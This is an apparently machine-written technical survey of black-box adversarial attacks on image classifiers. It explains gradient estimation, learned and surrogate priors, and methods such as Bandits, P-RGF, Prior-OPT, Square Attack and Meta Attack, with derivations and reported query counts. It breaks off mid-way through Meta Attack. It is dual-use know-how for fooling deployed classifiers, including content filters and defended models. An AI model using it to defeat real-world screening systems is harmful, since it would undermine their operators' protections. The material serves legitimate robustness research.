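# Learned priors for black-box adversarial attacks on image classifiers

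## Searching for an adversarial image by queries alone

An image classifier is a function, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns a probability for each class. Small changes to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice, can make the network misclassify the image. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the change is called an adversarial perturbation. An attacker who has the network's weights can find a perturbation quickly, because the gradient of the network's error gives the direction in which to change each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights and instead sends an image to the classifier under attack (the victim model), reads the output, alters the image and sends it again. Each exchange of an image for an output is called a query.

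Queries take time and money. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites a commercial service that screens images for nudity and charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, an attack of a million queries would cost about $2,400. Black-box attacks are also useful to people testing their own models. Some defences obscure the gradient without removing the adversarial examples, and *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) points out that a search that doesn't use the gradient provides another way to test such models.

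An attacker who knows nothing in advance has to treat every direction of change as equally promising. A prior is information the attacker has before the search and uses to decide which perturbations or directions to try first. Since 2019, researchers have developed learned priors by fitting this information to data from images, earlier attacks, or source models, which are classifiers the attacker can inspect in full. Almost all the experiments use public image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes), ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes), and tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 pixel images).

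### The attacker's problem

An image is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and $y$ is its true class. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ whose norm must stay within a bound, $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound that Ilyas and colleagues used on ImageNet, each colour value may change by up to about 13 of its 255 steps. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, so the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or faint changes to all of them. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) sets the $\ell_2$ bound at $\sqrt{0.001\,d}$, which allows a root-mean-square change of up to about 8 steps per value.

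An untargeted attack succeeds when the victim's top class is anything other than $y$. A targeted attack succeeds only when the top class is one the attacker chose beforehand, which takes many more queries. In *Query-Efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested ZOO, a 2017 attack that estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time, against a CIFAR-10 classifier. ZOO needed 8,192 queries on average for untargeted attacks and 66,400 for targeted ones.

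The information in each answer matters even more. A score-based attack uses the class probabilities or the logits, the raw numbers from which the network computes those probabilities, while a label-only attack uses only the top class. In targeted attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries with scores and 2.7 million with the top label alone. Every change to the image shifts the probabilities a little, but the label changes only when the image crosses the boundary between two classes, so most label-only queries provide no new information. One solution is to measure the distance to the boundary in a chosen direction, since that distance varies smoothly as the direction changes. But each measurement takes a binary search of several queries, as Ma, Xu and colleagues explain in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with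 Transfer-based Priors* (2025).

With scores, the attacker's task is a maximisation under two constraints:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad \text{using at most } Q \text{ queries to } f.$$

Here $f$ is the victim, $Q$ is the query budget for one image, and the loss $L$ grows as the victim's confidence in the true class falls. $L$ can be the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, or a margin, which is the log-probability of the most probable wrong class minus that of the true class. The margin is positive exactly when the victim misclassifies the image. A targeted attack instead uses a loss that grows with the probability of the chosen class. Nobody can solve this maximisation exactly for a network of realistic size. An attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the highest loss that a permitted perturbation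 could reach, and a failed attack does not prove that the image is safe.

### Estimating the gradient from answers

An attacker with the weights would solve the problem by projected gradient descent (the name has stuck, although the attacker climbs). The method takes a step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, moves the result back inside the norm ball if it has left it, and repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \eta\, g_t\big),$$

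where $g_t$ is the normalised gradient (under $\ell_\infty$, just its signs), $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the ball. The black-box attacker keeps this loop and replaces $g_t$ with an estimate built from differences between answers, known as a zeroth-order gradient estimate.

The obvious estimate goes one coordinate at a time. Writing $L(x)$ for the loss at image $x$ and $e_i$ for the vector with a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere,

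$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(x+\sigma e_i) - L(x-\sigma e_i)}{2\sigma}.$$

The attacker queries the classifier with one value raised by a small $\sigma$, then with it lowered by the same amount, and estimates the slope from the two outputs. A tiny-ImageNet picture has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 coordinates, so a full gradient estimate takes 24,576 queries, and the attack needs a new estimate at every step. Inception v3 takes inputs with 268,203 coordinates, so even a one-sided version, which uses one query per coordinate and one for the starting image, needs 268,204. ZOO uses shortcuts in practice, and Du and colleagues recorded an average of 25,344 queries for a whole untargeted attack on a tiny-ImageNet network, about as many as a single full gradient estimate requires. That is fewer than repeated full estimates would take, but still a lot for one picture.

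The second estimate probes random directions. The attacker draws $q$ random vectors $u_1,\dots,u_q$ and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{L(x+\sigma u_i) - L(x)}{\sigma}\, u_i .$$

Each fraction approximates the slope of the loss along $u_i$, and multiplying by $u_i$ turns that slope back into a vector. The estimate takes $q+1$ queries, whatever the size of the image; Cheng and colleagues used $q = 50$ on ImageNet. Ilyas and colleagues used a variant called natural evolution strategies (NES), which draws Gaussian noise in pairs, each vector with its negative, to make the average less noisy. A smaller $\sigma$ brings the fraction closer to the true slope, until rounding and noise in the answers outweigh the difference being measured.

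Fifty directions out of 268,203 are far too few to reconstruct the gradient, but the attack needs much less than that. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) took a true gradient, kept the correct sign on a random 20% of its coordinates and gave the rest random signs. About 60% of the signs were then correct, compared with 50% for guessing. One step of size 0.05 along this vector still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images.

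### Random search

The other basic search never estimates a gradient. It starts from some perturbation $\delta_0$, draws a random change $v$ from a proposal distribution, spends one query on the changed image, and keeps the change only if the loss went up:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \Pi(\delta_t + v) & \text{if this raises the loss,}\\ \delta_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Random search uses only whether the loss rose, not by how much. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, give this as the reason why methods that only compare values often need more queries than finite differences do. Yet Yatsura and colleagues (2021) describe random search as the state of the art among black-box attacks. Both can be true because random search can use a prior in its proposal distribution, and the proposals in successful attacks are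 far from uniform noise. Square Attack, for instance, pastes in coloured squares whose size follows a schedule its designers tuned by hand.

### What a prior is worth in queries

One measure of how much a prior helps gradient estimation is the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated gradient and the true gradient. It is 1 when the two lie along the same line and 0 when they are perpendicular.

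The squared cosine is the right quantity because the guaranteed gain from a step is proportional to it. Suppose the slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most $\beta$. A step of length $\eta$ along a unit vector $v$ then raises the loss by at least $\eta\,(\nabla L\cdot v) - \tfrac12 \beta\eta^2$. The best step length, $\eta = (\nabla L\cdot v)/\beta$, guarantees a gain of $(\nabla L\cdot v)^2/2\beta$, which is the squared cosine times $\|\nabla L\|^2/2\beta$. Cheng and colleagues prove this single-step bound (for minimisation, with the signs reversed) from smoothness alone. Their convergence rates also assume a convex function, and a neural network's loss is not convex in the image, so only the single-step bound applies directly to attacks.

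Suppose the attacker has measured the slope along $q$ mutually perpendicular directions. Let $g$ be the gradient scaled to length 1.

The measurements say nothing about the part of $g$ that lies outside the span of the probed directions. The best estimate is therefore the projection of $g$ onto that span, and its squared cosine with $g$ is the sum of the squared components,

$$C = (g\cdot u_1)^2 + \dots + (g\cdot u_q)^2 .$$

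These squares would add up to 1 over a complete set of $d$ perpendicular directions, by Pythagoras. If the directions are random, each square has the same average, $1/d$, so the expected value of $C$ is $q/d$. For a CIFAR-10 image, $d$ = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, so with $q = 50$ the expected value is 50/3,072, or about 0.016.

Add one prior direction $p$ whose cosine with the gradient is 0.3. One further query measures the slope along it, and it captures $0.3^2 = 0.09$ of the total by itself. The remaining 0.91 is spread over the other 3,071 dimensions. Fifty random directions at right angles to $p$ catch 50/3,071 of that remainder on average, so

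$$\mathbb{E}[C] = 0.09 + 0.91\times\frac{50}{3071} \approx 0.105 .$$

With random directions alone, the attacker would need about 0.105 × 3,072 ≈ 322 of them to reach 0.105, which is 272 more than the original fifty. The prior direction alone is equivalent to 0.09 × 3,072 ≈ 276 random ones, slightly more than 272, because the fifty now search only the 91% that the prior left over. A cosine of 0.3 is an angle of more than 72 degrees, which most people would call a bad guess, but it reduces the number of directions needed for this step from 322 to 51.

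The number of random directions a prior is worth grows in proportion to the dimension. At Inception v3's input size, the same cosine would be worth about 24,000 random directions. On CIFAR-10, a prior beats a random direction as soon as its cosine exceeds $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018. A useless prior does little harm. With a cosine of 0, the formula gives $q/(d-1)$, slightly more than $q/d$, and the attacker has lost one query. This protection depends on measuring the slope along $p$ before trusting it, so an attack that simply follows its prior doesn't have it.

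A cosine of 0.3 is plausible for a learned prior. Du and colleagues trained a network to predict gradients and compared its output with the true gradients of a tiny-ImageNet victim. The average cosine was 0.356 in untargeted attacks and 0.225 in targeted ones, though these figures somewhat overstate the prior's accuracy because the network had already adapted to the victim's answers. The calculated saving applies to a single step and cannot be assumed to hold over a whole attack, because a prior's cosine can drop as the image changes. Cheng and colleagues saw this drop in their own attacks when they took the direction from another classifier's gradient.

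The same calculation measures the loss from seeing only labels. Some label-only attacks skip the binary search and use one query per direction to find whether the distance to the boundary grows or shrinks, but not by how much. Ma and colleagues derive an expected squared cosine of $\frac{1}{d}\big(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1\big)$ for such an estimate. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $q = 50$, that is about 0.0105, roughly a third below what exact slopes would give.

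### Training a prior to adapt

The simplest way to learn a prior is to collect images and their gradients on a source model, then train a network to predict the gradients from the images. But the victim model has different gradients, so many learned priors come from meta-training. This means training a network on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one with little data, which for an attacker means few queries.

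The standard recipe is MAML, from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. It looks for starting weights $\theta$ from which a step or two of ordinary training does well on any task of the family. An inner loop takes task $i$, with loss $\mathcal L_i$, and adapts to it using a handful of examples:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal L_i(\theta).$$

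The outer loop then tests each adapted $\theta_i'$ on fresh examples from the same task and changes the starting point so that this test would have gone better:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\, \nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal L_i(\theta_i').$$

(Here $\beta$ is a step size, not the smoothness constant above.) Because $\theta_i'$ is the result of a gradient step, the outer update differentiates through a gradient, which requires second derivatives. The computation required grows with the number of inner steps.

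Reptile, which Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, introduced, drops the second derivatives. It samples a task, trains on it for $k$ ordinary steps to reach weights $\tilde\theta$, and moves the starting point part of the way there:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\,(\tilde\theta - \theta).$$

It also does not need to split each task's data into examples for adapting and examples for testing. With one step ($k = 1$), this is just training on all tasks at once. Nichol and colleagues expand the update in a Taylor series and find that $k > 1$ adds a term that makes gradients from different batches of the same task point in more similar directions, so that a step on one batch also helps on the others.

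Their toy example shows how Reptile differs from joint training. Each task is a sine wave with its own height and phase, and the network must predict the whole curve from ten points. The waves average to zero everywhere, so joint training learns only a flat line. Reptile's starting point also produces a roughly flat line, but after 32 gradient steps on ten points from a new wave, it fits that wave closely, even between the points. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) describes Reptile as using less time and memory than MAML, but says it has a weaker theoretical basis and may perform slightly worse in some settings.

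Applying meta-learning to attacks requires defining a task. Du and colleagues treated each source model as a task, with images paired with that model's gradients as the data, so adapting to a new task means adapting to a new victim. Another option is to hold the model fixed and treat each image as a task, so that the prior learns to adapt to new images. Yatsura and colleagues write their objective as an average over model-image pairs, but in their main experiments they trained on a single network and varied only the image. Their method has no inner loop of weight updates. The trained component's weights stay frozen during an attack, and it responds to the attack's progress so far.

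This choice determines what a later test can show. Meta-learning researchers normally measure performance on tasks held out from training. When the tasks are models, the held-out task is a victim model whose gradients were not used to train the prior. A victim that is just a deeper version of a source model is an easier test than one with a different architecture.

### Measuring an attack

The success rate is the share of attacked images that the victim misclassifies within the query budget or, in a targeted attack, assigns to the chosen class. It means little unless the budget and norm bound are reported with it. Ilyas and colleagues reached 99.2% in targeted score-based attacks that allowed up to a million queries per image, while Cheng and colleagues set the limit at 10,000.

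Papers usually report the mean number of queries alongside the success rate, and sometimes the median, which is less affected by a few very long attacks. Most compute the mean over successful attacks only, which can be very misleading. *Prior Convictions*, by Ilyas and colleagues, compared NES with a new attack that reuses gradient information from earlier steps, under an $\ell_\infty$ bound and a budget of 10,000 queries. The new attack looked slightly worse by mean queries per success, at 1,781 against 1,735 for NES, but it failed on only 11.6% of the images, while NES failed on 22.2%. The images that only the new attack solved were presumably harder and raised its mean. On the images that NES had solved, the new attack averaged 1,214 queries, 30% fewer than NES.

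An attack that gives up early on difficult images can thus have a low mean query count. One fix is to compare attacks on a common set of images, as Ilyas and colleagues did. Another is to count each failure as using the full query budget, which on their numbers gives means of about 3,570 queries for NES and 2,730 for the newer attack. A median over all images, with failures counted as longer than any success, also works if more than half the attacks succeed.

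Robust accuracy avoids this problem by fixing the query budget in advance. It is the share of all test images that the victim still classifies correctly after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. A victim that gets 90% of clean images right and loses 40% of those within 1,000 queries has a robust accuracy of 54% at 1,000 queries. This measure suits adversarially trained models, which are trained on adversarial examples to resist them. Most attacks on such models fail, so a mean over the successes would describe only a small minority of unusually easy images. The budget still has to match the attack, because a schedule tuned for 5,000 queries may work poorly with 500, so Yatsura and colleagues test at budgets from several hundred queries to several thousand.

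## 2018 to 2020: priors designed by hand or taken from one surrogate

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues argue that NES was already close to the best estimator for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient. Each measured slope gives one linear equation in the gradient's components, and a step of the attack produces far fewer equations than there are unknowns. Least squares picks the shortest vector that satisfies them all, which is the lowest-error answer when the attacker has no reason to favour one gradient over another. They argue that NES gives nearly the same vector, but their proof is weaker than this claim. It bounds the difference between the two estimates' inner products with the gradient. For 100 queries at ImageNet size, the bound is 1.25 times the gradient's squared length, which is uninformative because the difference can never exceed 1 times that length squared.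 The claim is still plausible because the two estimates agree when the directions are exactly perpendicular, and random directions in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular. To save more queries, attackers therefore had to know something about the gradient beforehand.

### Bandits: a running guess at the gradient

The gradient changes direction slowly during an attack, a regularity that Ilyas and colleagues call the time-dependent prior. They compared the true gradients at successive steps of NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that the cosine similarity was typically about 0.9. A clear correlation remained when they lengthened the steps to an $\ell_2$ norm of 4, a typical limit for a whole perturbation. With a cosine of 0.9, the direction of the previous gradient would account for 81% of the current gradient's squared length. The attacker only has an estimate of the previous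 gradient, though, so the real gain is smaller.

Their data-dependent prior is that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. They cut the gradients of 5,000 images into square tiles, replaced each tile with its average and found that the result still had a fairly high cosine with the original, even for large tiles. An attacker who searches only for gradients made of 6 × 6 pixel tiles, the size used in their attacks, has to estimate 7,500 numbers for an Inception v3 input instead of about 268,000. If the cosine is $t$, a share $t^2$ of the gradient's squared length lies in the tiled space. On average, $q$ random directions there capture $36\,t^2 q/d$ of the squared length, compared with $q/d$ in the full $d$-dimensional space, so $t$ only has to exceed 1/6 for tiling to help.

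Their attack, Bandits, takes its name from bandit optimisation, in which a player picks an action each round and learns only what that action cost. The attacker keeps a running guess $m_t$ at the gradient. At each step, the attacker draws a random vector $u$, nudges the guess both ways along it, and spends two queries:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{L\big(x_t+\sigma(m_t+\kappa u)\big)-L\big(x_t+\sigma(m_t-\kappa u)\big)}{\sigma\kappa}\,u .$$

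The image then moves along the guess, and the guess absorbs the new measurement:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x_t+\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\|m_t\|}\Big),\qquad m_{t+1}=m_t+\gamma\,\Delta_t .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the length of the probe, $\kappa$ the size of the nudge and $\gamma$ the weight of new information. For small $\sigma$, the contribution of $m_t$ cancels in the subtraction and leaves about twice the slope along $u$. The guess is therefore a running total of slopes measured at every step so far. NES, as Ilyas and colleagues configured it, took 100 samples per step under $\ell_\infty$ and then started the next estimate from nothing. To add the data-dependent prior, the attacker keeps $m_t$ and $u$ in the tiled space and enlarges them before each query. (Under $\ell_\infty$, a multiplicative update replaces the addition and keeps every entry of the guess between −1 and 1.)

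With a budget of 10,000 queries on Inception v3, Bandits with both priors failed on 4.6% of images under $\ell_\infty$, compared with 22.2% for NES. On the images that NES solved, Bandits needed 703 queries on average and NES 1,735. Under $\ell_2$, the averages were 999 for Bandits and 2,938 for NES. Most of the $\ell_2$ saving came from the tiles, since the time prior alone reduced the average only to 2,421.

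VGG16 was an exception. With settings tuned on Inception v3, Bandits failed on 17.2% of images under $\ell_2$ and NES on 11.6%, and the two used almost the same number of queries on the images where NES succeeded. A bug may explain part of this result. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) report that the released Bandits code chose its test images without normalising the pixel values as the networks required. After fixing the bug, they measured a 10.2% failure rate for Bandits on a VGG-16 network. Their comparison does not include NES, so the corrected difference is unknown.

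Results from Cheng and colleagues also suggest that the tiles matter more than the running guess. They attacked Inception v3 under a looser $\ell_2$ bound. Bandits with the time prior alone succeeded on 92.4% of images with a mean of 1,560 queries, which was worse than random directions with no prior (97.7% and 1,309). Random directions in a tiled space succeeded on 99.1% with a mean of 910 queries. Bandits with both priors used a similar number of queries (874) and succeeded on 97.2%.

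### Weighting a surrogate's gradient

An attacker with a surrogate can compute its gradient at the current image without querying the victim. The difficulty is deciding how far to trust it. Cheng and colleagues solved this with P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free), which mixes the surrogate's direction into every random probe. If $v$ is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, each probe is

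$$u_i=\sqrt{\lambda}\,v+\sqrt{1-\lambda}\,w_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to $v$. With $\lambda=1$ the attacker probes only the surrogate's direction, and with $\lambda=0$ never probes it.

To choose $\lambda$, they minimise the error that remains after the estimate has its best possible length. Let $g$ be the true gradient scaled to length 1 and $\hat g$ the average of the measured slopes times their directions. For any scaling factor $b$,

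$$\mathbb{E}\|g-b\hat g\|^2=1-2bN+b^2M,\qquad N=\mathbb{E}[g\cdot\hat g],\quad M=\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2 .$$

The best factor is $b=N/M$, which leaves an error of $1-N^2/M$. So the attacker wants the largest $N^2/M$, the share of the gradient's squared length that the estimate recovers. Write $\alpha$ for the cosine between $v$ and $g$, and $c=(1-\alpha^2)/(d-1)$ for the average share along one random direction perpendicular to $v$. Multiplying out the averages gives

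$$N=\lambda\alpha^2+(1-\lambda)c,\qquad M=\frac{N}{q}+\Big(1-\frac1q\Big)\Big(\lambda^2\alpha^2+\frac{(1-\lambda)^2c}{d-1}\Big).$$

The term $N/q$ comes from pairing each probe with itself, and the rest comes from pairs of different probes. Setting the derivative of $N^2/M$ to zero yields

$$\lambda^*=\frac{(1-\alpha^2)\big(\alpha^2(d+2q-2)-1\big)}{2\alpha^2dq-\alpha^4d(d+2q-2)-1}$$

as long as $\alpha^2$ lies between two cut-offs. When $\alpha^2\le 1/(d+2q-2)$, the surrogate is no better than a random direction and $\lambda^*=0$. When $\alpha^2\ge(2q-1)/(d+2q-2)$, $\lambda^*=1$ and the attacker uses the surrogate's gradient as it stands, with no random probes at all. This upper condition is the same as $\alpha^2\ge(2q-1)c$, so the surrogate takes over once its single direction holds about twice as much of the gradient as $q$ random directions together.

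For a CIFAR-10 image and $q=50$, the upper cut-off is a cosine of about 0.18. The surrogate in the earlier squared-cosine calculation has a cosine of 0.3, well above the cut-off, so P-RGF would skip the fifty random probes and recover 0.09 of the gradient's squared length. Using all 51 measurements would recover 0.105. At Inception v3's input size, the cut-off drops to 0.019. P-RGF's mixing is less efficient for a middling surrogate. At a cosine of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, $\lambda^*$ is 0.014 and the estimate recovers about 0.019, barely more than the 0.016 from random probes alone. Measuring the surrogate's slope separately and adding fifty perpendicular random directions would recover 0.026.

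The attacker must estimate $\alpha$ from the victim's outputs. One query measures the slope along $v$, and if it is negative, the attacker reverses $v$. Dividing this slope by the gradient's length gives the cosine $\alpha$. The squared slope along a random direction is on average $1/d$ of the gradient's squared length, so $d$ times the mean squared slope along a few random directions estimates that squared length. Cheng and colleagues used ten directions and repeated the measurement every ten steps. With a poor surrogate, the attack therefore wastes a few queries on this check and then falls back on random probing. In their attacks on Inception v3, the average $\lambda^*$ fell along with the surrogate's cosine.

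They used one surrogate, ResNet-152, against three other ImageNet classifiers. The table shows mean queries per successful untargeted attack under $\ell_2$. All success rates were between 96.5% and 99.8%.

| Victim | Random directions only | Surrogate, fixed $\lambda=0.5$ | Surrogate, computed $\lambda^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 1,309 | 1,119 | 745 |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 710 | 331 |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 635 | 265 |

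A fixed weight saved few queries, and at 0.5 it also lowered the success rate on all three victims. The computed weight reduced queries by 61% on ResNet-50, a smaller network from the surrogate's family, and by 43% on Inception v3. Using tiles reduced queries further. When the attacks with and without the surrogate both used tiles, adding the surrogate lowered the mean number of queries from 910 to 649 on Inception v3 and from 429 to 232 on ResNet-50.

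Cheng and colleagues also attacked three defences that alter the image before or during classification. Against random resizing and padding, the surrogate raised the success rate from 19.5% to 60.4%. Against a network trained to remove adversarial noise, the success rate rose only from 50.3% to 51.4%, though the successful attacks took fewer queries.

### Several surrogates when only labels are visible

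Checking a surrogate in this way takes few queries when the victim returns scores. When it returns only labels, measuring each slope requires a binary search. In earlier label-only attacks that used a surrogate, researchers set its weight by hand. Ma and colleagues introduced Prior-OPT in 2025 to weight several surrogates by their measured quality. It extends Sign-OPT, a label-only attack that searches for the direction $\theta$ in which the victim's decision boundary is closest to the image.

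The useful information from a surrogate would be the gradient of its boundary distance with respect to $\theta$, but the binary search that finds this distance doesn't provide a gradient. Ma and colleagues instead find the distance to the surrogate's boundary along $\theta$, hold it fixed, and differentiate the surrogate's margin with respect to $\theta$. They use the implicit function theorem to prove that the result lies along the same line as the gradient of the distance.

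Sign-OPT spends one query per direction and learns only the sign of the slope. Applying the same test to a surrogate's direction gives it the same weight as each of the random ones, however good it is. Prior-OPT keeps the one-query test for the random directions, adds them up with their signs into a single unit vector $r$, and then measures real slopes for $r$ and for each surrogate direction $p_i$:

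$$\hat g=\sum_{i=1}^{s}\frac{\rho(\theta+\sigma p_i)-\rho(\theta)}{\sigma}\,p_i+\frac{\rho(\theta+\sigma r)-\rho(\theta)}{\sigma}\,r .$$

Here $\rho(\theta)$ is the distance to the victim's boundary. The attacker first makes all the directions perpendicular to one another. A useless surrogate gets a slope near zero, so it adds almost nothing to the sum. For a CIFAR-10 image, fifty directions and one surrogate with a cosine of 0.3, Ma and colleagues' formulas give an expected squared cosine of 0.019 if the attacker uses signs for everything and 0.099 with Prior-OPT. An attacker with access to scores would get 0.105, but the Prior-OPT figure doesn't count the queries spent on binary searches.

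They measured success by the average $\ell_2$ size of the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far for each of 1,000 ImageNet images, so lower is better. The victim models included ResNet-101, which is a convolutional network like the surrogate, ResNet-50. They also included two vision transformers, Swin and GC ViT, which divide the image into patches and relate the patches to each other.

| Victim | Queries | No surrogate (Sign-OPT) | One surrogate | Five surrogates |
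|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2,000 | 21.2 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Swin | 2,000 | 53.4 | 39.4 | 12.1 |
| Swin | 10,000 | 9.9 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| GC ViT | 2,000 | 35.8 | 29.1 | 10.4 |
| GC ViT | 10,000 | 7.2 | 5.9 | 2.2 |

Using a single surrogate cut the perturbation by two-thirds on ResNet-101 after 2,000 queries, but only by about a quarter on Swin. The large gains on the transformers came from adding transformer or hybrid surrogates.

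Against another transformer, ViT, using ResNet-50 as the only surrogate made the final result worse. The mean perturbation after 10,000 queries was 5.20, compared with 4.57 for Sign-OPT, probably because even a useless surrogate requires a binary search at every step. Adding the hybrid ConViT as a second surrogate reduced it to 3.61. In targeted attacks on ViT, Prior-OPT did worse than Sign-OPT even with both surrogates, reaching 12.65 after 20,000 queries compared with 8.27. Using only signs instead of measured weights, with the same two surrogates, gave 7.54, so measured weights are clearly better only in untargeted attacks and in the early part of targeted ones.

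### Square Attack and its schedule

Square Attack is a random search that uses no surrogate and estimates no gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed its proposals using what they knew about successful perturbations.

Successful $\ell_\infty$ perturbations usually change every colour value by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down. The attack tries only perturbations of this kind, except where a value would fall outside 0 to 1. It starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide, choosing whether to add or subtract $\varepsilon$ for each stripe and colour channel. Convolutional networks are unusually sensitive to this pattern. On VGG-16, the median attack took one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the successfully attacked images. Each later proposal picks a square at a random position and sets the perturbation across the whole square to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$,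 drawn at random for each colour channel. The attack uses the margin as its loss.

The squares suit convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. A filter responds most strongly when the change covers all of it, and among shapes of equal area, a square fits the whole filter in the most positions. A 3 × 3 filter fits in 16 positions inside a 6 × 6 square, but in only 10 inside a 3 × 12 strip. Using one sign across the square applies the data prior again. If neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, changes with the same sign add up, whereas random signs mostly cancel.

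Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices separately on ResNet-50. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and also using one sign per channel reduced it to 73. Replacing the stripes with a random start raised the mean from 73 to 91 and the median from 11 to 26.

The attacker must also choose the size of the square, which covers a fraction $p$ of the pixels. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attacker halves $p$ after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. For other budgets, these query counts scale in proportion. If $p$ starts at 0.05 on a 224 × 224 image, the side of the square shrinks from 50 pixels to 3. Large squares make quick progress at the start, but later they overwrite parts of the perturbation that already work.

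Much of the tuning is in this schedule because the size of the change is always $\varepsilon$, and the position and signs are drawn uniformly at random. Only the schedule determines how the search behaves as it progresses, and it depends only on the query count. At a given query count, an image on which every recent proposal has failed gets the same square size as one on which the loss is still changing quickly. The designers also changed the schedule's starting value between experiments, using 0.05 for untargeted $\ell_\infty$ attacks on ImageNet, 0.01 for targeted ones, 0.3 for several defended models and 0.8 for adversarially trained models on MNIST.

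They report that the starting value matters little. On ResNet-50, every value from 0.0125 to 0.4 gave a 100% success rate and a mean below 140 queries. But the worst mean was almost twice the best, and ResNet-50 is easy to attack. Half the attacks at the recommended setting ended within 11 queries, around the first halving, so the experiment gives little evidence about the later schedule or about models that take thousands of queries to fool.

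AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that Croce and Hein released in 2020 for testing defences, includes Square Attack and runs it on every victim model with a budget of 5,000 queries and a starting fraction of 0.8. The first squares on a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, are therefore 29 pixels wide. Fixed settings remove the need to choose a starting fraction for each model, but the schedule is not tuned to any particular model.

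Square Attack performed well even with a hand-made schedule. Under $\ell_\infty$ with $\varepsilon=0.05$, it averaged 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16, while the corrected version of Bandits needed 957, 727 and 394 and failed more often. On an adversarially trained MNIST model, 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each reduced robust accuracy to 88.25%, close to the 88.13% reached by the best attack with full access to the weights. Its weakest results were in targeted $\ell_2$ attacks on Inception v3, where it failed on 33.5% of images and Bandits failed on 24.5%. These figures can't be compared with P-RGF's, because Cheng and colleagues allowed P-RGF an $\ell_2$ perturbation of about 16 on Inception v3, while Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed Square Attack only 5.

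None of these methods uses earlier attacks to improve later ones, so an attacker who has already fooled a victim model on a thousand images can expect to need as many queries for the next image as for the previous ones. Bandits resets its running gradient estimate to zero for each new image. P-RGF and Prior-OPT take their directions from networks trained only to classify images, and Square Attack follows the same schedule regardless of how earlier attacks went.

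## 2019: a network meta-trained to predict the victim's gradient

In June 2019, Du and colleagues released Meta Attack, which keeps its prior in the weights of a network trained on gradients from several source models. The network predicts the victim's gradient from an image, and the attacker retrains the network during the attack using slopes measured on the victim. P-RGF also takes its direction from another model, but that model stays fixed during the attack, and the attacker can only adjust how much weight to give it.

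### Training on several models' gradients

Du and colleagues took 10,000 training images from each dataset and computed the gradient of each source model's loss at every image. For CIFAR-10, the source models were VGG13, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, and the victim was ResNet18. For tiny-ImageNet, the sources were VGG13, VGG16 and ResNet18, and the victims were VGG19 and ResNet34, deeper versions of the sources. The loss is the margin with its sign reversed, and it is zero once the model misclassifies the image.

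The network, written $A_\theta$, is structured like an autoencoder. Four convolutional layers compress the image to a coarse grid, and four more enlarge it back to the original size. The network learns to output one gradient value for each input value, rather than to reproduce its input as an ordinary autoencoder does. None of its layers depends on the image size, so the same design works for CIFAR-10 and tiny-ImageNet. MNIST needs a separate version because its images have a single colour channel.

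Du and colleagues train the network with Reptile, treating each source model as a task. The loss for each task is the squared error between the network's output and that model's gradients on a small random batch of images. Each Reptile update averages the weight changes from all the source models.

It is unclear how much meta-learning this involves, since Reptile with a single inner step is just joint training. Du and colleagues write that the inner loop can take one step or several, but their pseudocode shows one, and they do not report how many they used in their experiments. With a single step, the network would learn to predict the average of the source models' gradients for each image.

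### Free predictions and paid corrections

During an attack, the network predicts the gradient on most steps. The attacker changes the image only at the $q$ coordinates with the largest predicted values, then uses one query to check whether the victim's label has changed.

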